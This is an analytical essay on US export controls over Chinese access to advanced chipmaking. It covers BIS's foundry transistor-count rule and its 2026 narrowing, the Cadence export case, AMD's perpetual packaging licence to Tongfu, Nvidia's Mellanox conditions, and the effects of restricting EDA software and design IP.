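For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has increasingly focused its controls on the foundries that make them. In January 2025 it set out to address the problem that a foundry often doesn't know what it is making. A customer can understate a chip's performance, or order a modest-looking die and have another company combine several in one package. BIS noted that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that even with the file, the foundry may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. It also said that companies had repeatedly tried to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. The best-known example is the Ascend dies that TSMC made on an intermediary's order.

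BIS therefore stopped relying on what the designer said. The rule starts from a presumption that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Unless the foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption, it has to treat the chip as one. The rule offered three ways to do so:

1. The designer has BIS's trust. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Companies based in Taiwan or in certain allied countries could also count as authorised if the foundry reported on them to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 this second status has lasted only 180 days from the date on which the designer applies for the approved list.
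2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Under BIS's method, the foundry calculates the total by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results for all the dies in the package.

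TSMC's original 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion corresponds to

30,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 330 square millimetres.

At 16 nanometres, with about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip at the transistor limit would need more than 1,000 square millimetres, which is larger than any single die a lithography machine can print. A customer using that process could exceed the limit only by putting several dies in one package.

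Huawei's design suggests that a chip below the transistor limit could still be an advanced AI chip, which BIS considered very unlikely. A 330-square-millimetre chip with the same speed for its area as the 910C's dies would perform about 194 trillion 16-bit operations a second, giving it a TPP of 3,100 and a performance density of 9.4. The AI-chip entry covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Shipping such a chip to China without a licence would still be illegal, but the foundry could not tell from the transistor count that the chip was covered. It would again have to rely on its customer's honesty or its own analysis.

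### How the November 2026 rule narrowed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026 by reducing the ways certain designers can overcome the presumption. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean trade newspaper, the second and third routes no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern. They also no longer apply to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. 이 writes that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up a disguised subsidiary in South-East Asia and dividing an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the limit.

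| Way to clear a chip | Chinese designer before 19 November 2026 | Chinese designer now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Foundry confirms the transistor count | Open | Closed |
| Approved packager confirms the count | Open | Closed |
| Individual export licence | Possible | Possible |

*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, provided their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC will also check customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or Japan. One source said some Chinese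 AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day of the change, though Reuters could not establish on what terms.

The rule also covers chips that have nothing to do with data centres. Xiaomi says its 3-nanometre phone processor has 19 billion transistors, which would have comfortably passed the 2025 test. TSMC must now presume that it is an AI chip because Xiaomi is based in Beijing. Xiaomi therefore seems to need a licence or an exception to have TSMC keep making it, and BIS may grant one. Chinese phone-chip designers had a lawful route to the best factories in 2025, and that route now depends on US permission.

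To apply both rules, a foundry needs to know only the process, the die area, the packaging and the customer. It doesn't have to ask whether the designer started from a foreign licence, trained its engineers at Imagination or created the whole design itself, so a Chinese company with an original design faces the same presumption as one with a copy. The designer keeps its files and can still improve them in simulation and have a version made at 28 nanometres.

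A Chinese designer can also take the design to SMIC. US rules formally cover much of what SMIC makes because it uses American equipment, but it has kept producing Huawei's processors. TSMC and Samsung comply with the foundry rules because they could lose more in the United States than they would gain from a Chinese order. In effect, the rules can confine a Chinese designer to Chinese factories, which is a far greater disadvantage for a large AI chip than for a small one.

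### The Cadence case

Criminal enforcement also requires a company that US authorities can reach. In July 2025 Cadence, a leading American EDA company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break the export rules. The Justice Department said Cadence had supplied design software, hardware and design IP to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it used American components in supercomputers that BIS believed supported nuclear-weapons work.

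Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center and installed hardware on its campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Some staff hid the customer's identity from Cadence's own export-compliance team. Cadence later transferred some of the technology to Phytium, a processor designer closely connected with the university. The conspiracy lasted until April 2021, when BIS also listed Phytium.

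Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times what it had earned from the sales. That should make other suppliers more careful about whom they sell to. The case also shows that enforcement can be slow, since more than ten years passed between the first illegal sales and the plea. Cadence had ordinary commercial licences with its customer, and prosecutors could prove the crime largely because sales staff had written about it in emails.

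Cadence's violation began when the university was listed in February 2015. Its earlier, lawful sales to the university were not part of the crime, although they may have included the same software. The penalties fell on Cadence as the supplier. By then, Phytium's engineers had spent years using American tools and design IP to develop server processors on Arm's architecture, and no American court could take away what they had learned.

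## AMD's permanent packaging licence to Tongfu and the remedies that remain

While AMD was arranging its processor licence for Hygon, it was selling most of its packaging business to another Chinese company, Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics, now called Tongfu. Hygon's licence covered one generation of processor and earned AMD a royalty, whereas Tongfu received a free and permanent right to use AMD's packaging technology with its purchase. No export rule since then has ended that right.

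### The sale

AMD gave up its chip factories in 2009 but kept two plants for packaging and testing, in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and in Penang, Malaysia. In October 2015 it agreed to sell 85% of both to Tongfu for about $371 million and keep the other 15%. AMD said the sale would let it concentrate on chip design, but it was also losing money, and DatacenterDynamics' *AMD is dumping its chip assembly and test facilities* described the purpose as patching holes in its balance sheet. The managers and about 1,700 employees went with the plants. The sale closed in April 2016 and left AMD with roughly $320 million after taxes and other costs, according to Hartware's *AMD and Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics Co., Ltd. Close On Semiconductor Assembly* (2016).

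China's state chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, provided about three-quarters of the purchase money, according to Wilcox (2026) in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation. Tongfu called the deal an "embodiment of national strategy and will". Wilcox says the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States did not review the sale, because it looked like the routine restructuring of a company leaving manufacturing.

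### The terms of the licence

AMD told American investors that it had given the two plants' new owners a non-exclusive, perpetual and irrevocable licence, but it didn't publish the agreement. Tongfu described the terms more fully in a December 2016 reply to China's securities regulator that Wilcox translates.

| Term | What it means |
|---|---|
| Non-exclusive | AMD can license the same technology to others |
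| Global | The rights are not confined to one country's patents |
| Fully paid and free | The ventures owe no royalties |
| Non-transferable | The ventures can't pass the licence to another company |
| Permanent | The licence has no end date |
| Irrevocable | AMD can't withdraw it |
| Survives other agreements | It continues even if AMD sells its last 15% |
| Tied to two sites | The ventures may use the technology only at the Suzhou and Penang plants |
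| Open to other customers | The plants may use it for "AMD and other customers" |

The licence belongs to the joint ventures that own the plants, so Tongfu's other factories have no right to use AMD's methods. AMD would find this limit hard to police. A licensor that collects royalties usually gets regular reports on what the licensee has made, but AMD collects no royalties. Tongfu can also move engineers between its sites, and they will take their general skills with them.

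The limit to two sites may also be less strict than it appears. In 2022 the Penang venture announced a new factory at Batu Kawan, elsewhere in Penang state. It would cost about $454 million and bring the venture's Malaysian floor space to more than 2.3 million square feet. Whether the licence covers this factory depends on how the agreement defines the Penang facility, and the terms in Tongfu's filing leave that unclear.

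When AMD sold the plants, it licensed the technology it was using there, and none of the published terms obliges it to hand over later methods. A licence that AMD could cancel would not have been much safer, because Tongfu bought two working factories and their staff, who would still have known how to run them. The power to cancel would mainly have helped AMD in court, or in warning off foreign customers wary of using a packaging company in a legal dispute.

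### From routine work to a limit on AI chips

The plants' main technique was flip-chip packaging. A machine puts tiny balls of solder on the face of a die, turns the die over onto a base with matching contacts, and heats it until the solder melts and joins the two. Resin then fills the gap so that the joints don't crack as the chip warms and cools. IBM introduced the method in the 1960s, and by 2015 packaging companies in several countries offered it.

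AI chips need far more connections. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory has 1,024 data wires, too many to fit side by side in an ordinary base. Manufacturers therefore put the processor and the memory on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with much finer wiring. They can also stack dies and join copper directly to copper, without solder. A square grid of contacts spaced *p* millimetres apart has (1/*p*)² contacts per square millimetre. The spacings below are typical.

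| Method | Spacing | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip on an ordinary base | 0.13 mm | about 60 |
| Small solder bumps on an interposer | 0.04 mm | about 600 |
| Direct copper bonding | 0.009 mm | about 12,000 |

Wilcox notes that in 2011 China's State Council called for extending tax benefits to packaging in order to complete the country's chip industry. When the AMD sale closed, Tongfu's chairman, Shi Mingda, said the deal would lift the company's flip-chip packaging to a "world-class level". He also expected "advanced" packaging to supply 70% of Tongfu's revenue, though in 2016 that term still included flip-chip.

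Epoch AI's estimates suggest that memory is a tighter limit on Huawei this year than packaging, although a Chinese securities report said in March 2026 that advanced packaging and testing would set the upper limit on the supply of computing power. The two limits are closely linked, because an AI processor can't use a memory stack until someone packages them together.

### How far Wilcox's argument holds

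Wilcox argues that American export rules can't reach the technology AMD licensed, that this technology is the foundation for packaging AI chips, and that punishing Tongfu would now hurt AMD.

Basic packaging skills are necessary for the newer methods of combining dies, but they are far from sufficient. Even a chip with an interposer ends up on an ordinary base, and the packaging company attaches it by the flip-chip method. But AMD has TSMC package its MI300X AI accelerator, which it would hardly need to do if the plants it sold could do the same work. Tongfu said in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" the newer methods, but that doesn't show it learned them from AMD.

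Chinese companies also had other sources of packaging technology. In 2015 JCET, another Chinese packaging company, gained a large flip-chip business by buying STATS ChipPAC of Singapore, also with money from the Big Fund. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that the push into packaging for AI now extends well beyond the largest companies to specialists and start-ups. AMD's technology probably saved Tongfu some years, but China would probably have advanced packaging today even without it.

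There is little evidence that Tongfu has used AMD's technology for other customers. Tongfu's 2016 filing names Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. That was three years before the United States restricted Huawei. Wilcox found no public filing since then that shows Tongfu using the technology for anyone but AMD, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether its Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend chips. He also points to Malaysia's May 2025 plan to install Ascend chips, which its government withdrew within a day under American pressure, but that plan is not evidence of where the chips were packaged.

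His legal claim should distinguish the knowledge from the chips. No rule stops Tongfu from using what it learned, but the foundry rule of January 2025 limits the advanced chips on which it can use that knowledge, at least those from foundries that follow American rules. BIS has approved 24 packaging companies, six of them South Korean according to 이, and none Chinese. The Penang venture can't join them because its parent is in China. It can still package AMD's processors because AMD is an approved designer. Neither it nor Tongfu could clear an advanced chip for a designer without that status.

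The November 2026 rule changes little here. It closed the approved-packager route to Chinese designers, but Tongfu was never part of that route. The rule's licence requirement for Malaysia applies to the Penang venture, which is only 15% American-owned, but the venture probably already needed a licence because its parent is Chinese. None of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster list ends an old technology licence, so Wilcox's central point still holds.

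### Putting Tongfu on the Entity List

BIS can list a company if it has specific reasons to believe that the company is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, or is likely to. A committee of several departments decides by majority vote. As of April 2026, Tongfu was on no American export-control list.

Listing Tongfu would cut it off from American machines, spare parts, software and advice, unless BIS granted licences. It would not cancel AMD's licence to Tongfu, just as listing Hygon did not stop it from using Zen. BIS might also have to list the two ventures separately. In September 2025 it extended the list to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). If BIS didn't renew the suspension, listing Tongfu would now cover both ventures.

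AMD would bear much of the cost. It bought $1.5 billion of services from the ventures in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. At that rate, it pays them as much every ten weeks as Tongfu paid for its 85% stake. The sales at risk are much larger than the purchases, because AMD can't ship a processor without a package. If packaging and testing came to a tenth of a processor's price, $1.5 billion of services would support $15 billion of sales. AMD's package designs and test programs are American technology, so AMD would need permission to send them to the ventures even if TSMC had made the dies in Taiwan.

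Wilcox says no other supplier could absorb this volume. That is plausible if AMD had to switch suddenly, but he gives no capacity figures, and AMD could move the work over several years. BIS could list Tongfu and license AMD's existing business, much as it gave some of Huawei's suppliers temporary permission in 2019. This would protect AMD, but Tongfu would keep its best customer and the experience it gains from AMD's orders. A listing therefore makes more sense as a response to evidence that Tongfu is packaging Huawei's AI chips than as a way to undo the 2016 sale.

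### Reviewing old deals

The foreign-investment committee can review a completed deal at any time if nobody notified it of the deal. In 2019 it made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had begun buying in 2016. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business because of a purchase it had made in 2017.

Those cases involved businesses in the United States. AMD sold plants in China and Malaysia, and it isn't clear that either counts as an American business. Wilcox adds that the regulations don't say whether the committee can reopen a technology licence older than the 2018 reform of its powers. An early draft of that reform would have covered almost exactly this kind of deal, by letting the committee review American companies that contributed technology and support to foreign joint ventures. Congress removed that part after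 industry objected and left such transfers to export controls.

Even if the committee had jurisdiction, it would have few remedies. It could recommend that the president make Tongfu sell the plants, but the Chinese and Malaysian governments would not be obliged to enforce the order. A forced sale would also interrupt AMD's production, and the engineers would keep their knowledge. Old deals are still worth examining, mainly to learn what Chinese companies hold.

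The United States has since begun to review some outbound investment. Since January 2025, Treasury Department rules have forbidden American companies to enter certain joint ventures with Chinese companies that do advanced packaging, defined as packaging that supports interposers or stacked dies. A flip-chip plant like those AMD sold might well fall outside that definition, so the rules could fail to cover a transfer that seems routine now but matters later.

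### Conditions on approvals and limits on support

BIS (2026) attached conditions to sales of the H200, and it could do the same with other approvals. Wilcox asks whether BIS should take a similar approach to packaging companies and refuse future approvals to those that hold irrevocable American licences. This rule would not affect Tongfu, which can't get approval anyway, and it might penalise a Korean or Taiwanese company for a harmless contract.

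BIS would do better to put the condition on chip designers, who want a place on its approved list. On 7 April 2026 BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December, so the 180-day limit on provisional status will start later than 13 April, as first planned. BIS could require approved designers to include an end date and a list of permitted customers in any new technology licence for a Chinese-owned company. American suppliers would probably earn less from such licences, and some customers would turn to suppliers elsewhere. But the government would not have to recover anything, because the supplier would keep the right to stop.

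The same condition might improve the old licence a little. AMD can't revoke the licence, but the two sides can agree to change it, and AMD's orders give it leverage. AMD might offer a longer purchasing contract if the ventures promised not to package chips for Huawei. Tongfu would want compensation in some form, and AMD would need a way to check that the ventures kept their promise.

Limits on future support are the most practical of these remedies. BIS can tell a company by letter that a particular transfer needs a licence, even if the control list places no strict controls on the item. BIS could let AMD send the plants what they need to package each new processor, but forbid AMD from helping them develop interposers or copper bonding. AMD would lose little, since TSMC already does that work for it.

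This would slow Tongfu only if other suppliers joined in. Much of the know-how comes with the machines, and some of their most important makers are outside the United States, including Besi of the Netherlands in copper bonding and Disco of Japan in thinning and cutting wafers. Ordinary support is also hard to separate from teaching. An AMD engineer who explains why a new package keeps warping is both helping to ship AMD's own product and teaching the plant something it can use for the next customer.

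### Disclosure and Nvidia's promises over Mellanox

These remedies work only if officials know what the old agreements contain. American securities rules require companies to file contracts that matter to investors, but allow them to leave out some attachments and confidential terms. A licence can matter to national security even if it is too small for investors to care about. In AMD's case, the clause about other customers appeared in a Chinese filing but not in the American one.

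Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in 2020 shows a similar problem in a much larger deal. Mellanox, an Israeli company, made equipment that connects processors in a data centre. Because it had customers in China, the Chinese competition regulator had to approve the purchase. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026) reports that the regulator imposed seven conditions and published five. Under the published conditions, Nvidia had to keep supplying China on fair terms, could not force customers to buy its processors and networking equipment together, and had to keep both working with rival products. It also had to protect other manufacturers' information and keep certain software open-source.

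On 2 December 2026 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees that Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States, one of the promises that had stayed confidential. *Nvidia's secret deal with China* (Primack, 2026) describes this as a promise to keep the company's engineers in Israel. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, called it a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November, objected to the word "secret" and preferred "non-public agreement". Readers of the regulator's decision in 2020 could see that it left out two conditions, but not what they were.

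Teter said the promise made no difference to export controls and admitted that he didn't know why China wanted it. But according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), he also told the committees that the Chinese side did not want Mellanox technology to become "U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer get. That is a concern about export controls, which apply to Israeli technology only in certain cases, such as under the foreign direct product rule. BIS has widened that rule considerably since 2020, so the promise probably protects Chinese buyers less than their government hoped.

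It is less certain how much the agreement helped China. CBS News (2026) reports that it helped state-controlled companies get around American controls and buy thousands of chips. Primack quotes a version in which Chinese companies used Mellanox equipment to get more out of Nvidia's weaker, permitted chips. This makes technical sense, because developers train large models on thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and a faster network reduces the time they spend waiting. Primack thinks the equipment helped the Chinese company DeepSeek build the model that surprised the industry in early 2025. DeepSeek's technical report supports part of this, since it describes 2,048 Nvidia H800s connected by InfiniBand, the type of network Mellanox was known for.

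But Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to sell this equipment in China even without a promise. The terms requiring it to keep selling were also among the five published ones, so the confidential promise probably had little to do with DeepSeek.

Beijing has gained some leverage from the conditions. In December 2024 its regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken them, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had. An American company's promise to keep supplying China can conflict with a later American export rule, so officials writing such a rule would want to know about the promise first. Nvidia could apply to have the conditions removed after six years, from 2026, but the Chinese regulator decides whether to remove them.

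The government could collect this information without publishing it. BIS can already require companies to answer confidential surveys about the defence industrial base, and it could use one to ask chip companies for every permanent licence and every promise to a foreign regulator that concerns China. A standing duty to report would probably need a new law. Congress could add one to the export-control legislation that the leaders of both House committees want it to pass before the end of 2026. Companies would have some legal work to do, though AMD and Nvidia would each have had to file only a few pages. Companies would also risk leaks, and a Chinese partner might refuse terms that the US government could read.

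## Whether withholding design IP slows China or makes it independent

If new licences had end dates, the US government could more easily cut a Chinese chip designer off from foreign IP. But the designer would still have chips to finish, and whether the cut-off was a good idea would largely depend on what it did next.

Some argue that withholding design IP would backfire. In their view, a Chinese company cut off from American IP would buy a worse product from a Chinese supplier, report the faults and perhaps lend engineers to fix them. Eventually the supplier could also attract customers who still had access to American products. Meanwhile, the American supplier would have less money for research.

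Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument about finished AI chips. It predicts that a shortage of American chips will bring more investment to Huawei. It adds that Huawei's huge sales of phones and other devices outside the United States give foreign companies a reason to choose its data-centre chips too, once they are nearly as good as American ones. It recommends selling China capable chips, but not the best. The point about investment also applies to design IP, but the one about devices mostly doesn't, because phone buyers don't know who designed the memory controller.

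Kleinhans (2022) is more confident about restrictions. In *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, a working paper funded partly by the US State Department, he argues that the United States and its allies can use design software to hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term, because only a few companies make the software and new companies struggle to enter the market. Chinese engineers would have to work with worse tools for years and would design worse chips as a result.

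Restrictions are also not the only reason China has developed substitutes. In the 1990s the Chinese government was already giving 100 million yuan to seven design companies, including the forerunner of Empyrean, now China's largest supplier of design software (Reinsch and Junusova, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, CSIS, 2025).

A restriction might make work harder for Chinese designers for five years and then leave them independent. Its overall effect depends on how long the difficulty lasts and how much sooner a domestic substitute arrives than it would have anyway.

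### The six-week ban on design software

Design software (EDA) is the best available test. Every chip designer needs it, and three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold more than 85% of the world market, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). The United States has also restricted it in stages, so we can examine what happened after each stage.

Huawei lost its access from 2019. In August 2022 the United States restricted tools for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. This had little effect on Chinese companies at first, because no Chinese foundry could make these transistors and the American suppliers removed the feature from the versions they sold in China. In December 2024 BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List.

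The restrictions of May 2025 went much further, because they covered ordinary customers. Siemens learned of them on 23 May, according to TrendForce. On 29 May Synopsys (2025) announced that it had received a letter from BIS and was suspending its financial forecasts. BIS withdrew the restrictions in a second letter to Synopsys on 2 July, as the US side of the deal over rare earths.

The ban gave both sides of the argument some support while it lasted. TechNode (2025) reported an Empyrean marketing director's statement that the company now aimed to join the top tier of suppliers, but also warned that the ban could become a nightmare for Chinese chip designers. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, points out that one of these designers, GigaDevice, told investors in June that losing access to key software could harm its design work.

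*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) reported a further extension of the controls to design software on 17 September 2026, but it names no rule, document or official. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't mention design software in the summary of its November 2026 rule, and Morrison Foerster doesn't list it among the main changes. BIS could have acted by private letter, as it did in May 2025, so the report may be right, but it is unconfirmed.

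### What the American suppliers lost

Synopsys's sales in China were falling before the ban. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* reports a 29% fall in the last quarter the company had reported. Synopsys's chief executive partly blamed the cumulative effect of earlier restrictions. Over the whole financial year, which ended in October 2025, sales in China fell about 18%, according to MarketBeat (2025), or 22% without Ansys, a simulation company Synopsys bought in July.

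The ban's effects also continued after it was lifted. Synopsys's revenue from design IP fell by 7.7%, to $428 million, in the quarter to July 2025. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025* says that Chinese customers hesitated to sign multi-year contracts. A customer that has lost its tools once has good reason to keep a second supplier, even after the first one returns. But Synopsys also blamed its own poor planning and problems with a large foundry customer, so the ban accounts for only part of the fall.

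The claim that lost sales starve American research has much less support. Visible Alpha's figures imply that Synopsys earned about $990 million in China in the year before, so an 18% fall cost it about $180 million. Reinsch and Junusova say that design-software companies spend over 30% of their revenue on research. At 30%, the lost sales would have paid for

0.3 × $180 million = $54 million

of research. Synopsys's total revenue that year was a record $7.054 billion (Synopsys, 2025), which at the same rate would pay for about $2.1 billion. The loss therefore comes to around 2.5% of the research budget, and growth elsewhere more than replaced it.

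Cadence is in a similar position. It earned $550 million in China in 2024, or 12% of its revenue, down more than $100 million from the year before. Yet its total revenue grew 14% in 2025, and its design IP revenue grew nearly 25%. Much of this growth came from demand for AI chips, so losing Chinese customers would hurt Cadence more in a weaker market.

### Chinese suppliers' share of the market

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of China's design-software market | Main American restrictions on design software |
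|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.2% | Few |
| 2020 | 11.5% | Huawei cut off |
| 2022 | 12.5% | Gate-all-around tools, from August |

Reinsch and Junusova, who report these figures, say Chinese companies are slowly replacing American ones in this market. Most of the increase came between 2018 and 2020, when few companies besides Huawei had lost access. It could have come from Huawei looking for substitutes, from other companies fearing they would lose access too, or equally from Chinese subsidies.

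The figures for later years are too inconsistent to settle the question. Reinsch and Junusova cite a Shanghai consultancy that put the three leading suppliers' share of the Chinese market at 90% in 2021 and 80% in 2023, but elsewhere they give the share as about 70%. If Chinese suppliers already had more than 11%, the 90% figure can't be right unless the two estimates define the market differently. The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to have 22% by 2025. Empyrean, the largest of them, had 6% in 2024.

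Empyrean's accounts are a more reliable guide, and they don't show a boom. Its revenue grew by 38% in 2022, 27% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. In 2025, the year of the ban, it grew by only about 8%, to the 1.325 billion yuan reported in 中财网's *华大九天三重驱动突破成长瓶颈 EDA国产替代加速* (2026). The increase was roughly $14 million, less than a tenth of the sales Synopsys lost in China over nearly the same period. Customers must have taken most of that lost business to other suppliers or put off buying.

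Growth recovered slightly in the first half of 2026. 证券时报's *华大九天上半年营收同比增长12.95% 市场份额居本土EDA企业首位* reports results for all three Chinese design-software companies listed on the mainland:

| Company | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Empyrean | 13% | −45 |
| Primarius | 10% | −7 |
| Semitronix | 39% | 35 |

Semitronix also sells test equipment to factories, so its result is weaker evidence about design software. For comparison, the worldwide industry grew by 10.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q4 2025 Newsletter* (2026). Analysts quoted by 中财网 expected Empyrean to grow by more than 40% a year from 2026.

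These accounts may understate the shift to Chinese tools. Customers usually sign design-software contracts for several years, so some that decided to switch in 2025 won't have switched yet. Huawei has developed its own tools, which don't appear in any company's sales. Synopsys's managers also said they were losing customers to local alternatives where restrictions applied, according to Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Highlight Resilient Demand, Ansys Integration*.

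### Gaps in the Chinese tools

A chip designer needs tools for more than 40 steps, and the tools have to work together. In 2023 Chinese suppliers covered about 70% of the tool categories but had no complete set. An Empyrean representative compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers to build rockets. Experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova thought China was unlikely to have leading tools for at least another decade.

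The foundries make it even harder for a newcomer. A design tool has to predict how a circuit will behave when a particular factory makes it, so it needs a process design kit, a library of components and measurements that the foundry updates as often as every few weeks. The leading suppliers develop their tools alongside TSMC's and Samsung's new processes. Chinese suppliers can do the same with SMIC, but they learn about an older process. The frequent updates also make pirated software difficult to use for advanced chips, although piracy is common for simpler ones.

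Before Huawei lost access to American chip design tools, it bought ten-year licences for versions that can handle chips down to 7 nanometres, the class of process SMIC now uses for it. Huawei gets no updates or support, but it can still run the software. If it bought the last of these licences around 2019, the last will expire around the end of the decade, which gives it a deadline for replacing the tools.

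China's effort to build its own chip-design software seems to be making progress. In November 2026 Huawei joined tools from several Chinese developers into a working chain and tested it on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that Empyrean has been buying other companies to fill its gaps in checking designs, placing and routing gates, and simplifying logic. Those are some of the hardest steps, and the ones a designer of large processors can least do without. A working chain isn't necessarily competitive, though, because if its chips are 20% larger or slower than American software would have made them, Huawei pays for the difference on every wafer.

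Huawei's plan to stack circuits in layers could give Chinese suppliers a better opening. Such designs need new tools, because the software has to place gates in three dimensions and work out how heat escapes from the middle. In May 2026 researchers at Peking University announced a prototype, and Empyrean followed with a tool for checking stacked chips. American suppliers sell software for stacked chips too, but they can't develop it together with Huawei. Analysts nonetheless expect a steep climb before Chinese suppliers can break American dominance, according to Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*

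Reinsch and Junusova blame export controls for speeding up China's drive to replace American design technology. Some of their evidence doesn't support that. They note, for example, that the American share of chip-design revenue fell from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, but most of the controls they discuss came later. In their conclusion, which is milder than their introduction, they consider shortages of engineers and weak enforcement more serious threats to the American economy than Chinese substitution. The equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the report, along with the ESD Alliance, the trade group for design-software companies. All three would gain from looser controls, so the argument against controls deserves more scrutiny than the market data.

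### What RISC-V leaves to the designer

Design IP may be easier to replace than design software, since a Chinese company that can't license an Arm core can turn to RISC-V, a free instruction set with a growing stock of compilers and operating systems. The company can also add its own instructions, a right that no supplier or government can withdraw.

But it still needs a core and the other blocks that go into a chip, such as the circuits that connect it to memory. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* emphasises that the standard contains no sensitive IP and that companies compete on the processors they build with it. It quotes Serge Leef, who managed chip programmes at DARPA, as suggesting that RISC-V might save China 20 years of engineering. That is hard to believe, because the standard is a manual and contains no circuits. A good free core would save much more work than the standard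 does, and some Chinese groups are now publishing their own cores.

Chinese companies and institutes have embraced RISC-V. They make up 12 of the 24 premier members of the organisation that maintains the standard, compared with nine from the United States. Alibaba sells a family of RISC-V cores called XuanTie and uses RISC-V in a chip that controls data storage. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed XiangShan, a fast core whose code anyone can download. In March 2025 the government was reportedly preparing guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V nationwide.

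Export controls can explain only some of the interest in RISC-V. Alibaba introduced its first XuanTie cores in 2019, three years before Arm declined to license it the Neoverse V. Companies that face no restrictions also use RISC-V, because it is cheap and easy to adapt. Qualcomm had shipped more than 650 million RISC-V cores by the time CSIS wrote, and Nvidia expected to ship about a billion. The European Union is helping to fund a €240 million project to develop RISC-V chips, and India has a national programme. But the fear of restrictions did play a part. In late 2019 the organisation behind the RISC-V standard decided to move from Delaware to Switzerland so that political tensions wouldn't interfere with access.

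Most of those billions of cores are small controllers that do simple jobs inside a larger chip. Fast processors are much harder to design. In 2023, researchers in Edinburgh tested the SG2042, a 64-core server processor from Sophgo that uses Alibaba's cores. The x86 server processors they compared it with were four to eight times as fast on programs that used all the cores. Newer designs are much better. The XiangShan team designed its third generation to match Arm's Neoverse N2. Using simulation, the team estimated that it would score about 15 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs that its publisher retired in 2018.

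Even if XiangShan performs as its designers expect, it would only match a core that Arm could already license to China, not the faster V3. The restriction therefore still leaves Chinese companies that rely on RISC-V with somewhat slower cores. Hygon seems to have found another way around it by designing its own wide x86 cores. CSIS thought in 2025 that RISC-V would need at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer products. Much of that delay would come from software rather than circuits, so China's government could shorten it by making its own offices and state companies switch to RISC-V.

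Chinese suppliers of other design IP are still small. VeriSilicon, the largest, earned $133.6 million from it in 2022, about 2% of the $6.6 billion worldwide market. Its revenue had grown by over 22% in a year, only slightly faster than the market. But Chinese designers don't always need a large supplier. By 2022, Hygon had replaced its foreign interface blocks, partly with work by its own engineers. A substitute for a single block may take a few years to develop, whereas China has been working on a full set of design software for several decades.

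### Separating the controls from Chinese policy

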